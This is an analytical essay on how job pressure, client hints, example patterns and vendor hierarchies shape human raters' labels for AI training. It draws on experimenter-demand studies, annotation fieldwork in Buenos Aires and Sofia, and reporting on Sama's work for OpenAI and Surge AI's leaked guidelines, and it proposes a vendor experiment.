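De Quidt and colleagues describe the participant's decision with a short formula. An action a brings the participant some benefit v(a), and φ (phi) measures how much they want to please the experimenter:

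$$U(a) = v(a) + \varphi\, a\, E[h]$$

The value of h is +1 if the experimenter wants a high action and −1 if they want a low one, and E[h] is the participant's average guess. Someone with no idea what the experimenter wants has an E[h] of zero and acts as they would have anyway. The participant treats each signal as correct with probability p and as pure noise otherwise. Two independent signals, pointing in directions h₁ and h₂, combine like this:

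$$E[h] = \frac{h_1 p_1 + h_2 p_2}{1 + h_1 p_1 h_2 p_2}$$

The same formula can describe a rater who hasn't been told who the client is. On the ibuprofen question, let +1 mean that the client prefers the short answer A. The guidelines seem to favor A, and the rater gives that signal a p of 0.5. The team lead has said that the client likes detail, which the rater gives a p of 0.8. E[h] is then (0.5 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.4) = −0.5, so the rater sees a 75% chance that the client wants B. Raters who don't know the client are still under pressure, but they have to rely on secondhand signals, and a team lead's confident remark can outweigh the lab's own guidelines.

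The model doesn't specify why people want to please. It allows for motives such as expecting a reward, so fear of removal would make φ larger. De Quidt and colleagues estimated φ with a task in which people alternated between pressing two keys for ten minutes, some for no extra pay and some for one cent per 100 points. By their estimate, being certain the experimenter wanted high effort had the same effect as another 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the one-cent rate.

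Strong hints moved the unpaid group about 3.5 times as much as the group paid by the point, perhaps because pay for the task itself gives people a reason to ignore hints. But the difference did not appear with weak hints, and in other tasks people responded to hints about equally whether they were playing for real or imaginary money. Even if such pay does make people less responsive to hints, it can do little for raters, since vendors can seldom pay them for being right on a question with no answer key.

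### Revealing the hypothesis and paying people to confirm it

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 survey respondents, and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people read a news article about a white supremacist group seeking to hold a rally. Half saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech, and the hypothesis was that this would make them more willing to allow the rally.

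Telling participants the hypothesis made no consistent difference to the results. In one test, those who knew it were slightly less likely to confirm it, but the result didn't recur when Mummolo and Peterson repeated the experiment.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against a democracy. In an experiment about welfare, it increased the effect by about five points, which was a borderline result. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics, or when they pooled all the experiments that offered it.

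One of the five experiments closely resembles a preference comparison. People saw two news items, each with a headline and a source, and said which they would rather read. The hypothesis was that they would choose the source friendlier to their own party. To earn the bonus, they only had to pick that source, yet the bonus didn't change the results among 2,374 partisans recruited through Qualtrics. Of the paper's results, this one fits least well with the idea that raters will readily give up their own view for money.

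Even so, people who won't misreport for 25 cents may still do so to keep a job. The rater in the previous section's removal example stood to lose $45 on average from a failed label, 180 times as much.

Later experiments have mostly found small effects. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the strong "favor" wording with 236 students, 756 people on MTurk and 732 on Prolific. They tried to distort four standard results by pushing one side of each comparison up and the other down. Compared with people who saw no hint, MTurk participants moved by 0.15 standard deviations when asked for more and by 0.08 when asked for less. On Prolific, both shifts were 0.10. The students hardly responded.

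None of the three expected differences disappeared or reversed. In the fourth comparison, where earlier research had found no difference, the hints created a false one in both online samples. The shift was small, but the samples were large enough to make it statistically significant. AI labs train on far more labels, so even a small, consistent bias can leave a pattern for a reward model to learn, especially when raters find the choice close.

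Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found even less of an effect. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, they told a random share of 2,254 Prolific participants what each study was expected to show. These participants updated their beliefs about the hypothesis, but their behavior in a dictator game, judgments of a moral dilemma and attitudes toward a group showed no detectable change.

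These numbers are easier to compare when converted into labels. Suppose raters' leanings between two answers follow a bell curve, and a hint in one direction has half the effect of switching between opposite hints. The table below shows how the share choosing A would change if everyone heard a hint favoring B. The last column uses a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, close to what Winichakul and colleagues found with online participants.

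| Choose A without a hint | Weak hint, de Quidt and colleagues | Strong hint, de Quidt and colleagues | Strong hint, Winichakul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 48% | 56% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 77% |

Only one of these hints would reverse a majority, and only on the closer question. These effects are much smaller than the complete reversal in the removal example, but none of the participants in these experiments risked losing a project.

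### What could reconcile the results

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Mummolo and Peterson mostly told participants what the researchers expected, as de Quidt and colleagues did in their weak hints, and both teams found that such statements usually have small effects. The studies disagree about direct requests, which changed responses about three times as much in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues as in the later online ones. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the pool of participants may have changed since 2016 and 2017, or that their own design and stricter quality controls made the difference. Their wording may also have mattered, because they asked for a "higher action" in every task, which is vaguer than asking someone to give more money to another person.

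Also, De Quidt and colleagues measured how much people gave or worked, while Mummolo and Peterson measured the difference between two groups. If a hint made everyone five points more willing to allow the rally, whichever article they read, the difference between the groups would stay the same and Mummolo and Peterson would record no effect. A lab trains on the labels themselves, so a shift like this would distort its data.

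A participant who knows a hypothesis about two groups and wants to confirm it also has to work out what the other group saw and how their own answer affects the comparison. Mummolo and Peterson suspect that most participants couldn't produce the expected result even if they wanted to. This difficulty can't fully explain the result of the news experiment, because participants in it saw both options. A rater who has heard that the client likes detail only has to choose the more detailed answer.

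Inattention probably explains part of it. Many people who read an explicit statement of the hypothesis couldn't pick it out of a list a few minutes later, and the Qualtrics participants did worse than those on MTurk. In the representative panel that de Quidt and colleagues used, about 65% failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to hints. Vendors test, time and review their raters, so a full-time rater is likely to pay closer attention to instructions than someone filling in a survey.

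*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers openly told participants what to expect or do. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to what will happen at any one vendor. The effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46, a moderate move away from the hypothesis, to 0.89, a large move toward it.

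A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. Good design largely means hiding the hypothesis and keeping answers anonymous. Rating work lacks these safeguards, because a vendor tells raters what the client wants and keeps a record of each person's labels.

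MTurk workers faced a mild version of a rater's job risk. Requesters could reject their work, and most of the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues required an approval rate above 95%. If fear of losing access to work made people comply, MTurk workers should have responded more strongly than members of the representative panel. The two groups' responses differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against a reputation effect, because the groups differed in many other ways and nothing in the instructions suggested that the researchers would reject anyone for the "wrong" choice.

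### Copied instructions, peer agreement and visible labels

Raters can also follow a requester's lead without trying to please anyone. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 sets of test questions for language models, built between 2017 and 2020. Online workers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For each set, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

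On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the questions workers wrote followed it. In a set about how long events last, every example asked "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although workers could have asked for "the duration" or "how much time". In another set, about 36% of the examples asked for a name, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

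These counts alone don't prove copying, because some patterns are common in English. In the MultiRC set, a pattern covering questions such as "What is" and "What did" appeared in one of the seven examples but in about 40% of the workers' questions, which is hard to explain by imitation. Parmar and colleagues found stronger evidence of copying in two of the sets, where workers whose instructions had no examples used the dominant pattern much less often than workers whose instructions included them.

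Parmar and colleagues also found that models trained only on questions that followed the copied patterns did worse on questions that didn't. On the six sets where they tested two sizes of the T5 model, the drop was about 16% for the smaller and 8% for the larger. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so these percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the finding about workers doesn't depend on model size.

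The workers in this study wrote questions, whereas raters usually choose between answers supplied to them. Raters could still copy patterns from examples in a similar way. If the longer answer is the better one in eight of ten examples in the guidelines, raters may conclude that they should favor length, even if the lab chose those examples for their accuracy. This can happen without a reviewer enforcing it, and the lab may mistake the effect of its examples for the raters' own preferences. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. A lab could also check for copying by giving two groups of raters the same written rules but different examples, then comparing their labels.

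Scoring people on agreement doesn't always make their work worse. In experiments from the early 2010s on games that collect useful data from players, scoring people against one another produced better results than scoring them against known answers. Just telling people that their answers would be used as the standard for judging others also improved their work. Both findings fit the matching model, as long as players couldn't discover one another's opinions. The tasks also had right answers. Neither condition holds for a rater who compares two chatbot answers after a team lead has explained what reviewers like.

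Some raters also see a colleague's or a model's label before giving their own. Research on crowdwork often assumes that people work alone, but *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) studied workers who could talk freely with each other in real time, an idea borrowed from classrooms where students teach one another. People who change their answers after such a conversation, or after seeing someone else's label, may be giving in, or they may have learned something.

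An experiment that only counts how many people switch answers after seeing a reviewer's choice would count honest changes of mind as conformity. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that A is the better answer and then sees that a reviewer chose B. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time and judged independently, the rater's confidence in A should drop to 63%, so an honest rater still enters A. A rater who was only 65% sure should drop to 44%, so an honest rater switches to B.

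A better experiment would show two groups of raters the same labels and pay only one group for matching them. Both groups would have the same evidence about which answer is better, so if the paid group switched to the shown labels more often, the difference would come from the payment. Including some labels that the researchers know to be wrong would show how much switching reduces accuracy. The same design would work for labels suggested by a model.

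### An experiment inside a working vendor

None of the experiments described here varied the risk of losing work at a working vendor. Participants dealt directly with researchers, usually for a single session, while a rater may depend on one project for months of income and hear about the client only through a team lead. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about raters' wish to be helpful, but very little about their fear of losing work.

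A vendor could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning raters twice. It would first give some raters a written guarantee that their labels on a set of test batches could not count against them, while the rest worked under the usual rules. This would create a difference in risk, and it is fairer than threatening some of the raters. Within each group, the vendor would then tell a random half that the client prefers detailed answers and the other half that it prefers brief ones. Both statements could be true if the client ordered one batch in each style. The guidelines would still ask all raters to judge which answer helps the user more.

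The result to look for is how much more strongly the hints work when raters can lose their place:

$$D = (L_{\text{detailed}} - L_{\text{brief}})_{\text{usual rules}} - (L_{\text{detailed}} - L_{\text{brief}})_{\text{guarantee}}$$

Here L is the share of items on which raters choose the longer answer. If D is zero, raters follow the hints equally in both conditions, perhaps because they want to be helpful or take the hint as useful information. If D is positive, the risk of removal makes them follow the hints more closely. The batches should include some items, like the ibuprofen question, where specialists have established that the longer answer is wrong, and some where the shorter answer is wrong. The researchers could then see how often raters gave up a correct answer, as well as how often they gave up a preference.

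The guarantee might also make some raters careless. Careless raters would respond less to the hints, which could look like greater honesty. To check for this, the vendor could mix in easy items on which length doesn't help identify the better answer. If accuracy on those items fell only in the protected group, part of D would be due to reduced effort.

A large vendor could easily run this experiment. Suppose each rater labels 100 items and, because people have lasting tastes, any two labels by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. A total of about 340 raters, split evenly among the four groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting a D of ten percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a D of five points would take about 1,370 raters. It might be wise to assign whole teams to a group, since raters who share a chat channel would soon compare instructions, but this would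 require more raters.

The researchers would have to save each label before a reviewer could change it and keep reviewers from knowing which group a rater was in. They would also have to count everyone they had assigned to a group, including people the vendor removed partway through. Otherwise, the raters under the usual rules might seem to have adopted the client's preferences when those who disagreed had been removed.

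## Reviewers and managers at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria

Sociologists have studied vendors by watching people work and interviewing them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for other firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Miceli and colleagues concluded that the labels mainly reflected what clients and managers wanted. Most earlier research had blamed skewed labels on the prejudices of annotators, the people who do the labeling.

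The Buenos Aires office employed around 200 people, mostly young and from slums or very poor neighborhoods. They earned a regular wage of about $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum and well below the poverty line. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, who mostly worked from home for a set amount per picture. Both companies deliberately hired from poor or vulnerable groups. Miceli and colleagues chose these companies partly because they gave researchers access, and partly because the team expected power conflicts to be easier to see there. The fieldwork is therefore better evidence of how clients and managers impose labels than of how often they do.

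In Buenos Aires, reviewers confirmed or corrected the annotators' labels. Team leaders, project managers and quality assurance (QA) analysts ranked above the reviewers, and the client ranked above them all. In Sofia, an annotator whom the study calls Ali also briefed the others, answered their questions and reviewed their pictures, while Eva, the founder, dealt with clients and made the final check. Managers at larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India described similar layers. When asked what quality meant, people at all these companies said, in varying words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

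### Who settled a doubtful label

A Spanish client sent the Sofia company photographs of damaged cars. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage and classified its type and severity. If they were unsure about a scratch, they asked Ali on Slack. When annotators labeled similar damage differently, or Ali disliked their outlines, he called them into the office for what Eva called an alignment meeting. Ali didn't know what the labels were for. Eva thought the client was building an app for insurers but wasn't certain. Ali, who answered most of the questions, therefore had only the client's written instructions and example pictures to go by, and couldn't ask what would make the app work better.

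The Buenos Aires company had much more freedom in one project. A large local corporation gave several annotation companies the same trial job, counting and classifying the vehicles entering a gas station on video, and planned to hire the best team. The annotators had to devise the categories themselves. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a QA analyst named Nati watched the first hour of video together. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Annotators then proposed additions such as pickups, which the team leader and Nati approved. It was still unclear whether an SUV counted as a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

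Nati said they would settle questions in the usual way. Elisabeth, the reviewer, explained that annotators ask her, she asks the team leader, the team leader asks QA, and QA asks the client's contact. This time the client had left the choice to the company, so the team tried to guess what the client wanted. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes what appears to be the same project, in which the client wanted vehicle names in "neutral" Spanish, without Argentine idioms, and workers and managers argued over which words the client would consider neutral.

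To save time, each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle. This left no second count to compare with the first, and Nati said the client wouldn't pay for one. She still hoped that offering figures on quality would persuade the client to buy more hours.

A third project, in Sofia, raised no questions. A Bulgarian client wanted faces in phone photos labeled by sex, age group and ethnicity for a facial recognition system. The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, with none for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Ali couldn't remember anyone asking him about the project. When the researcher said it would be hard to tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the area around her eyes and said everything was clear. Eva said that if a doubt came up, the company would ask the client and usually obey.

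The companies kept no systematic record of who had decided such questions or why, so a client who receives the label "severe damage" can't tell whether the annotator saw it that way or Ali changed the annotator's mind. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same lack of records in a study with 34 interviews.

### Whether the annotators had a different view

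Miceli and colleagues explain the annotators' silence with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people then take for granted. In this account, annotators found the client's categories self-evident and accepted the client's right to choose them, because the client was paying and knew what the product was for. Annotators who saw things this way had no different judgment to hide from the reviewer.

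The interviews support the point about authority fairly well. Elisabeth recalled a project in which she was certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been "wrong all along", even though the disagreement was about what the client's instructions meant, and the client could settle that by saying what it wanted.

The evidence that annotators had learned to see the categories as self-evident is weaker. Annotators may find a label obvious because a manager taught them to, or because the object, such as a car door, is easy to recognize. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have annotators describe the pictures before seeing the client's list. The interview conditions in Sofia also limit the evidence. Most of the annotators there spoke limited English, a colleague sometimes translated, and the founder had proposed whom to interview.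 "Everything is clear" may have been the easiest or safest answer to give. In Buenos Aires, all six people interviewed for the 2020 paper had some role beyond ordinary annotation, such as reviewer or project manager.

The researchers also didn't measure how much annotators' own prejudices affected the labels. They could follow the questions that people raised, but not the ones that annotators settled alone. In the face project, the client chose the categories and each annotator decided which faces looked Korean, so the labels could contain both the client's assumptions and the annotator's. The fieldwork gives good reason to think that research had neglected the client's influence, but it can't show whether the client or the annotators had more influence.

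### What discourages questions

Miceli and Posada studied the Buenos Aires company, which they call Alamo, alongside three online platforms operating in Venezuela. They analyzed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. Some of the platform work resembled preference comparisons. In one task, workers saw two lists of search suggestions and said which was better.

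The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and they put the country's minimum wage at the time at about $1 a month. One had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and if a platform banned workers before they reached it, they lost the money.

Many instructions included threats. One document told workers "We value your individual opinion" but warned that those who gave low-quality answers would lose access and pay. Workers had no way of knowing which opinions the client would consider low quality. On all three platforms, they chose from fixed labels and couldn't add one or suggest a change. Two of the platforms showed an accuracy score at the top of the screen while people worked.

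The platforms checked accuracy by repeating items, using items with known answers and, as far as Miceli and Posada could establish, comparing workers with one another. Workers wrote guides in Spanish to help each other understand the English instructions and avoid answers that differed from the majority's. Such guides can raise agreement without improving accuracy, because workers who follow the same guide can make the same mistakes.

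Workers also thought it was risky to ask questions. Juan lost his account on one platform without an explanation and didn't ask for one in the official chat because he believed asking led to a ban. When workers on another platform found software errors that marked correct answers as wrong, they warned one another on Facebook and WhatsApp.

Alamo's workers had salaries and managers they could talk to, but their concerns rarely reached clients. The chain Elisabeth described has four handoffs between annotator and client. If people passed on half the objections at each handoff and settled or dropped the rest, one in 16 would reach the client.

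### When workers' comments reached the client

One of the three platforms, which the study calls Clickrating, let workers comment on the search results they were assessing. Miceli and Posada thought this made people more engaged. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, a short account of their research, they write that companies that accepted workers' feedback found and corrected errors faster. This is an observation from fieldwork, and they give no error counts or correction times. In interviews, clients said outsourcing companies cost more than platforms but delivered better data, partly because they could speak directly with project managers and act on feedback.

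Contact between managers and clients doesn't necessarily help annotators, however. Alamo's project managers and team leaders wrote instructions jointly with the company's largest client. For one project, the client asked workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity cards and make altered versions, to train a system that detects fakes. Some workers were uneasy, and their managers had to reassure them while revealing little about the client's plans, because Alamo had signed a confidentiality agreement.

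*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up at the same two companies that lasted until late 2021. Alamo began keeping an online handbook for each project. Some clients read the handbooks and added to them, but many workers had no access. One team leader said the focus had shifted to what clients wanted to see. The Sofia company recorded clients' instructions partly to prove it had followed them if a client complained, a record that protects the vendor even when the instruction was a mistake.

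The researchers also brought annotators and a client together. The client, a team of three researchers from a Nordic university, wanted people labeled in thermal video from a harbor, for a system that would raise an alarm if someone fell into the water. At an online workshop in 2021, the team listed questions they thought their annotators in Syria would need answered about labels, unusual cases and precision. The annotators added that they needed to know what the job paid and whether the footage could harm the people in it or those who had to watch it.

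Workers at the two companies wanted different information. The Sofia company paid by the project, and its workers asked most about pay. Alamo's workers had fixed salaries but regular performance reviews, and they asked what each client had in mind. This fits Prendergast's model, in which people have reason to learn the views of whoever evaluates them. At both companies, the researchers found that workers' feedback only occasionally changed the instructions.

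### When obedience is what the client needs

A client may have good reasons to want annotators to follow instructions strictly. An insurer's app needs everyone to grade the same dent in the same way, regardless of their personal ideas of severity. Annotators often wanted clear rules too, and the gas station team found its freedom stressful. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardization isn't harmful in itself. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), a study of how working conditions affect accuracy, found that clear rules and higher pay improve performance.

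The harm comes when an instruction is wrong or incomplete and the people who notice can't say so. One client's rules for labeling street scenes covered people sitting on the ground but not people lying there. The client eventually added a label for pedestrians lying down, but its definition also included people sitting on the ground. The old rule, which treated sitting people as ordinary pedestrians, stayed in the document, so annotators now had two labels for the same person. If the labels train self-driving cars, a mistake like this could be dangerous, and annotators can't fix it by following the instructions more carefully.

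Sometimes it isn't clear whether an instruction is wrong until the client says what it wants to learn. A worker named Gonzalo said that a client wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and that a Latino would see it differently. If the client only wants to enforce its own policy, Gonzalo should follow the policy. But if the client wants to know what Latin American users find hateful, its scoring system gives him a reason not to tell it.

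### Evidence from later rating work

The fieldwork at the two companies took place three years before ChatGPT. It covered image labeling and didn't measure whether labels were accurate, so it can't show how much a chatbot rater's preferences change under review. Later accounts of rating work suggest that some of the same practices continued, though not everywhere.

Anthropic's early work is a partial exception. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI labs collect and use human judgments, Anthropic selected productive US workers on MTurk and did not filter them by agreement. This removed one of the pressures to conform that Miceli and Posada found on the platforms. For Claude 3, however, Anthropic relied on outside companies to hire and manage raters, so its earlier practice is little evidence of how those companies checked them.

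*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports a practice similar to Eva's alignment meetings. Raters received individual reports and met in groups to discuss errors and agree on how to read the guidelines. But about 40% of them were researchers and specialists from the project, and the rating software let people send feedback. These raters were much closer to the people who wanted the ratings than the annotators in Sofia were to their Spanish client.

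Reviewers' corrections can also affect pay directly. In the video description project reported in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators lose a bonus if a reviewer has to fix their errors, and those who score well can become reviewers. A reviewer's pay for a set of videos rises from $15 when the annotator's accuracy is at least 90% to $35 when it is 30% or lower. The higher rate pays for the extra work of correcting poor descriptions, but it could also encourage reviewers to find fault. That risk is probably smaller for facts visible in a video than for preference comparisons.

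For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who ordered AI data work through platforms such as MTurk and Appen. These clients relied on entry requirements and trial tasks to identify good workers, often with little idea of who those workers were. Rothschild and colleagues point out that a worker who spots a problem has to reach someone with the power to act on it, usually through the platform and from a much weaker position. Commercial secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a chatbot behaves as its raters' instructions specified, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method.

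## Targets and instructions that labs say they did not set: Sama and Surge AI

Journalists have obtained internal documents from Sama and Surge AI, two vendors that worked for leading labs. In each case, the lab said it had not set a target or rule that the vendor's workers were supposed to follow.

### How many passages Sama's workers had to read

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, for labeling. OpenAI needed the labeled examples to train a filter that would detect violent, hateful and sexual text in ChatGPT's answers and in training data for later models. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama workers, who all asked to remain anonymous.

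These workers decided whether a passage described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, rather than comparing answers. OpenAI's definitions were the standard, so the workers' own tastes hardly mattered. The main risks to the labels' accuracy were haste and unclear definitions.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. About three dozen people did the work. The most junior, who made up most of the group, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the quality analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Sama said the $12.50 also paid for infrastructure, benefits, analysts and team leaders.

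The workers, Sama and OpenAI gave Perrigo different accounts of the conditions:

| | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare, because of pressure to produce | Available at any time, alone or in groups | Understood that Sama offered individual sessions |

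OpenAI's statement about targets is consistent with either number. Sama's managers may have set a target of 70 while team leaders asked for more, or one side may have misstated the figure. OpenAI had left Sama to manage the work, and seems to have learned about conditions there largely from Sama. OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that workers could opt out without penalty.

Three of the workers gave the higher figure. It can be roughly checked against what OpenAI said it ended up paying, about $150,000. At the contract rate, that covers 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts, which would produce about 93,000 labels at 70 passages a shift and 200,000 at 150. "Tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure better. But the check is inconclusive, because several people may have labeled the same passage, some of the paid hours may have gone to training, and workers may have fallen well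 short of their target.

The target determines how much time a worker can spend on each passage, which is almost eight minutes at 70 passages a shift and just over two at 250. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people take around four minutes to read 1,000 words. A worker with the higher target would have had to skim the long passages or make up the time on short ones.

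OpenAI also gained from faster labeling, whether or not it asked for it. It paid by the hour, so each label cost $1.61 at 70 passages a shift and 45 cents at 250. Sama earned the same hourly fee either way, so it had no direct reason under the contract to hurry workers. It may have wanted to look efficient to a client that could send more work, though no document in Perrigo's account confirms this.

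The workers' own bonuses for speed and accuracy were small. A junior worker who exceeded every target earned at most 12 cents an hour (about 9%) more than one who didn't. The extra pay for handling explicit material was much larger, at around $70 a month on top of a basic salary of $170. Anyone who opted out and moved to ordinary work would presumably have lost that money, even if Sama never punished them for it.

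### An unanswered question and a disputed order

In March 2022, a worker had to label an explicit story that began with a rape and later described the victim as reciprocating. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether the story counted as sexual violence. The document where she asked contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

She had done what a lab would want and had reached the lab directly, which few of the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia could do. But the passage still needed a label. If nobody at OpenAI answered, she or a quality analyst had to choose one, and whoever labeled the next such story would probably have followed that choice. Someone in Nairobi would then have decided for OpenAI whether a filter trained on those labels would treat later consent as canceling an earlier assault.

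Sama says the contracts ended because of a dispute over images. In February 2022, it began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 pictures, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. According to a billing document, some belonged to the category "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content and that, after the work began, OpenAI sent "additional instructions" that mentioned illegal categories. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material, had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt, and had not opened the pictures.

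Both companies could be telling the truth. OpenAI might have sent its full list of categories so that Sama could classify whatever turned up, and Sama might have read the list as an order for some of each. Nobody can test that guess without the text of the instructions. Sama also said that the employees dealing with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels, so by its account they passed on instructions they had no authority to accept. It said it had dismissed people over this.

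Staff in East Africa objected at once and Sama's executives acted, which is unusual among the cases in the previous section. The content was illegal and shocking, so staff had strong grounds to object. A rule that made workers slightly too lenient about threats, say, would have been much less likely to alarm anyone.

Four workers said their managers instead blamed the cancellation on an article TIME had published on February 14 about Sama's content moderators for Facebook. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work was ending. The article and the images may both have contributed. Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Most of the workers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

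### Sama's liquidation

Sama stopped all its language and moderation work in early 2023 to concentrate on labeling images, but it still depended heavily on Meta. In April 2026, Meta ended a project and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after failing to persuade Meta to keep the work there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

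These jobs were hard to replace. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes a randomized trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more than the comparison group, while those who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years. The gain came from getting into Sama, so a worker there had good reason to avoid annoying a supervisor.

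In November 2026, Sama was closing down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Former moderators had been trying to hold Meta responsible for psychological harm from the work. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes their case as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. Campaigners complain that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue the contractor, which in this case is being liquidated.

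The liquidation could also make it harder to find out whether team leaders on the OpenAI project asked for 70 passages or 250. Sama's chat messages, productivity records and uncorrected labels would show this. Unless OpenAI obtained copies, it has only the finished labels and its own correspondence, which may not include the number.

### Surge AI's list of websites

The disputed rule at Surge AI was in writing. Surge hires freelancers to rate and improve chatbots' answers. It signed up OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and has since worked for almost every leading lab, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

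In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a Surge spreadsheet of websites that freelancers should use, and others that they should avoid, while they worked on Anthropic's Claude. There were more than 120 approved sites. Surge had kept the spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder, where anyone could read it until Business Insider pointed this out, as Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* recounts. (Scale AI, another large vendor, had also left client documents open to the public.)

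A spreadsheet for gig workers fine-tuning Anthropic's AI listed approved sources, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred ones, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that it was made "by a third-party vendor without our involvement". Surge declined to comment on that point, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*.

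Anthropic denies making the spreadsheet, and Surge has not commented. A Surge manager could have built the list from something an Anthropic employee said in a call or adapted one made for a different client, or Surge could have drawn it up on its own. The reasons for barring particular sites are also unclear. *The New York Times* and Reddit have both sued AI companies over the use of their text, so legal caution is an obvious guess, but freelancers who received the list may have taken it as a ranking of reliability.

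The difference would affect their ratings. Suppose a user asks whether a certain phone tends to overheat, and the best evidence is a long Reddit thread by owners. A freelancer who thinks the ban is about copyright may still believe the thread and prefer an answer that agrees with it, while one who thinks the client considers Reddit unreliable may mark that answer down. On the ibuprofen question, the list would do little harm, since a medical journal is a good place to check a drug interaction.

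Nobody has shown that the list made Claude's answers worse, and it may have improved them by keeping freelancers away from poor sources. But Anthropic could not have known either way. If its researchers had noticed that Claude gave little weight to ordinary users' experiences, they could have searched their own guidelines without finding the cause.

### Safety guidelines with no known client

The same month, the business magazine Inc. found another Surge document open to the public, with rules on which dangerous questions a chatbot should answer. Under these rules, a chatbot should not explain how to break into an office building, but it could give a "general, high-level explanation" of avoiding security and looking for unlocked ways in. Futurism reports that the document made a similar distinction for 3D-printed guns.

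Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". It defended the provocative examples by comparing a model that learns about danger to a doctor who has to know what illness looks like. If the document was used only for internal research, labs' chatbots may not have learned from these rules. But in its statement, Surge did not identify any client whose policies the rules reflected, or say whether freelancers ever applied them to a client's project. Surge has so many clients that outsiders cannot determine either. The document should therefore not be treated as evidence of what Claude or ChatGPT learned to refuse.

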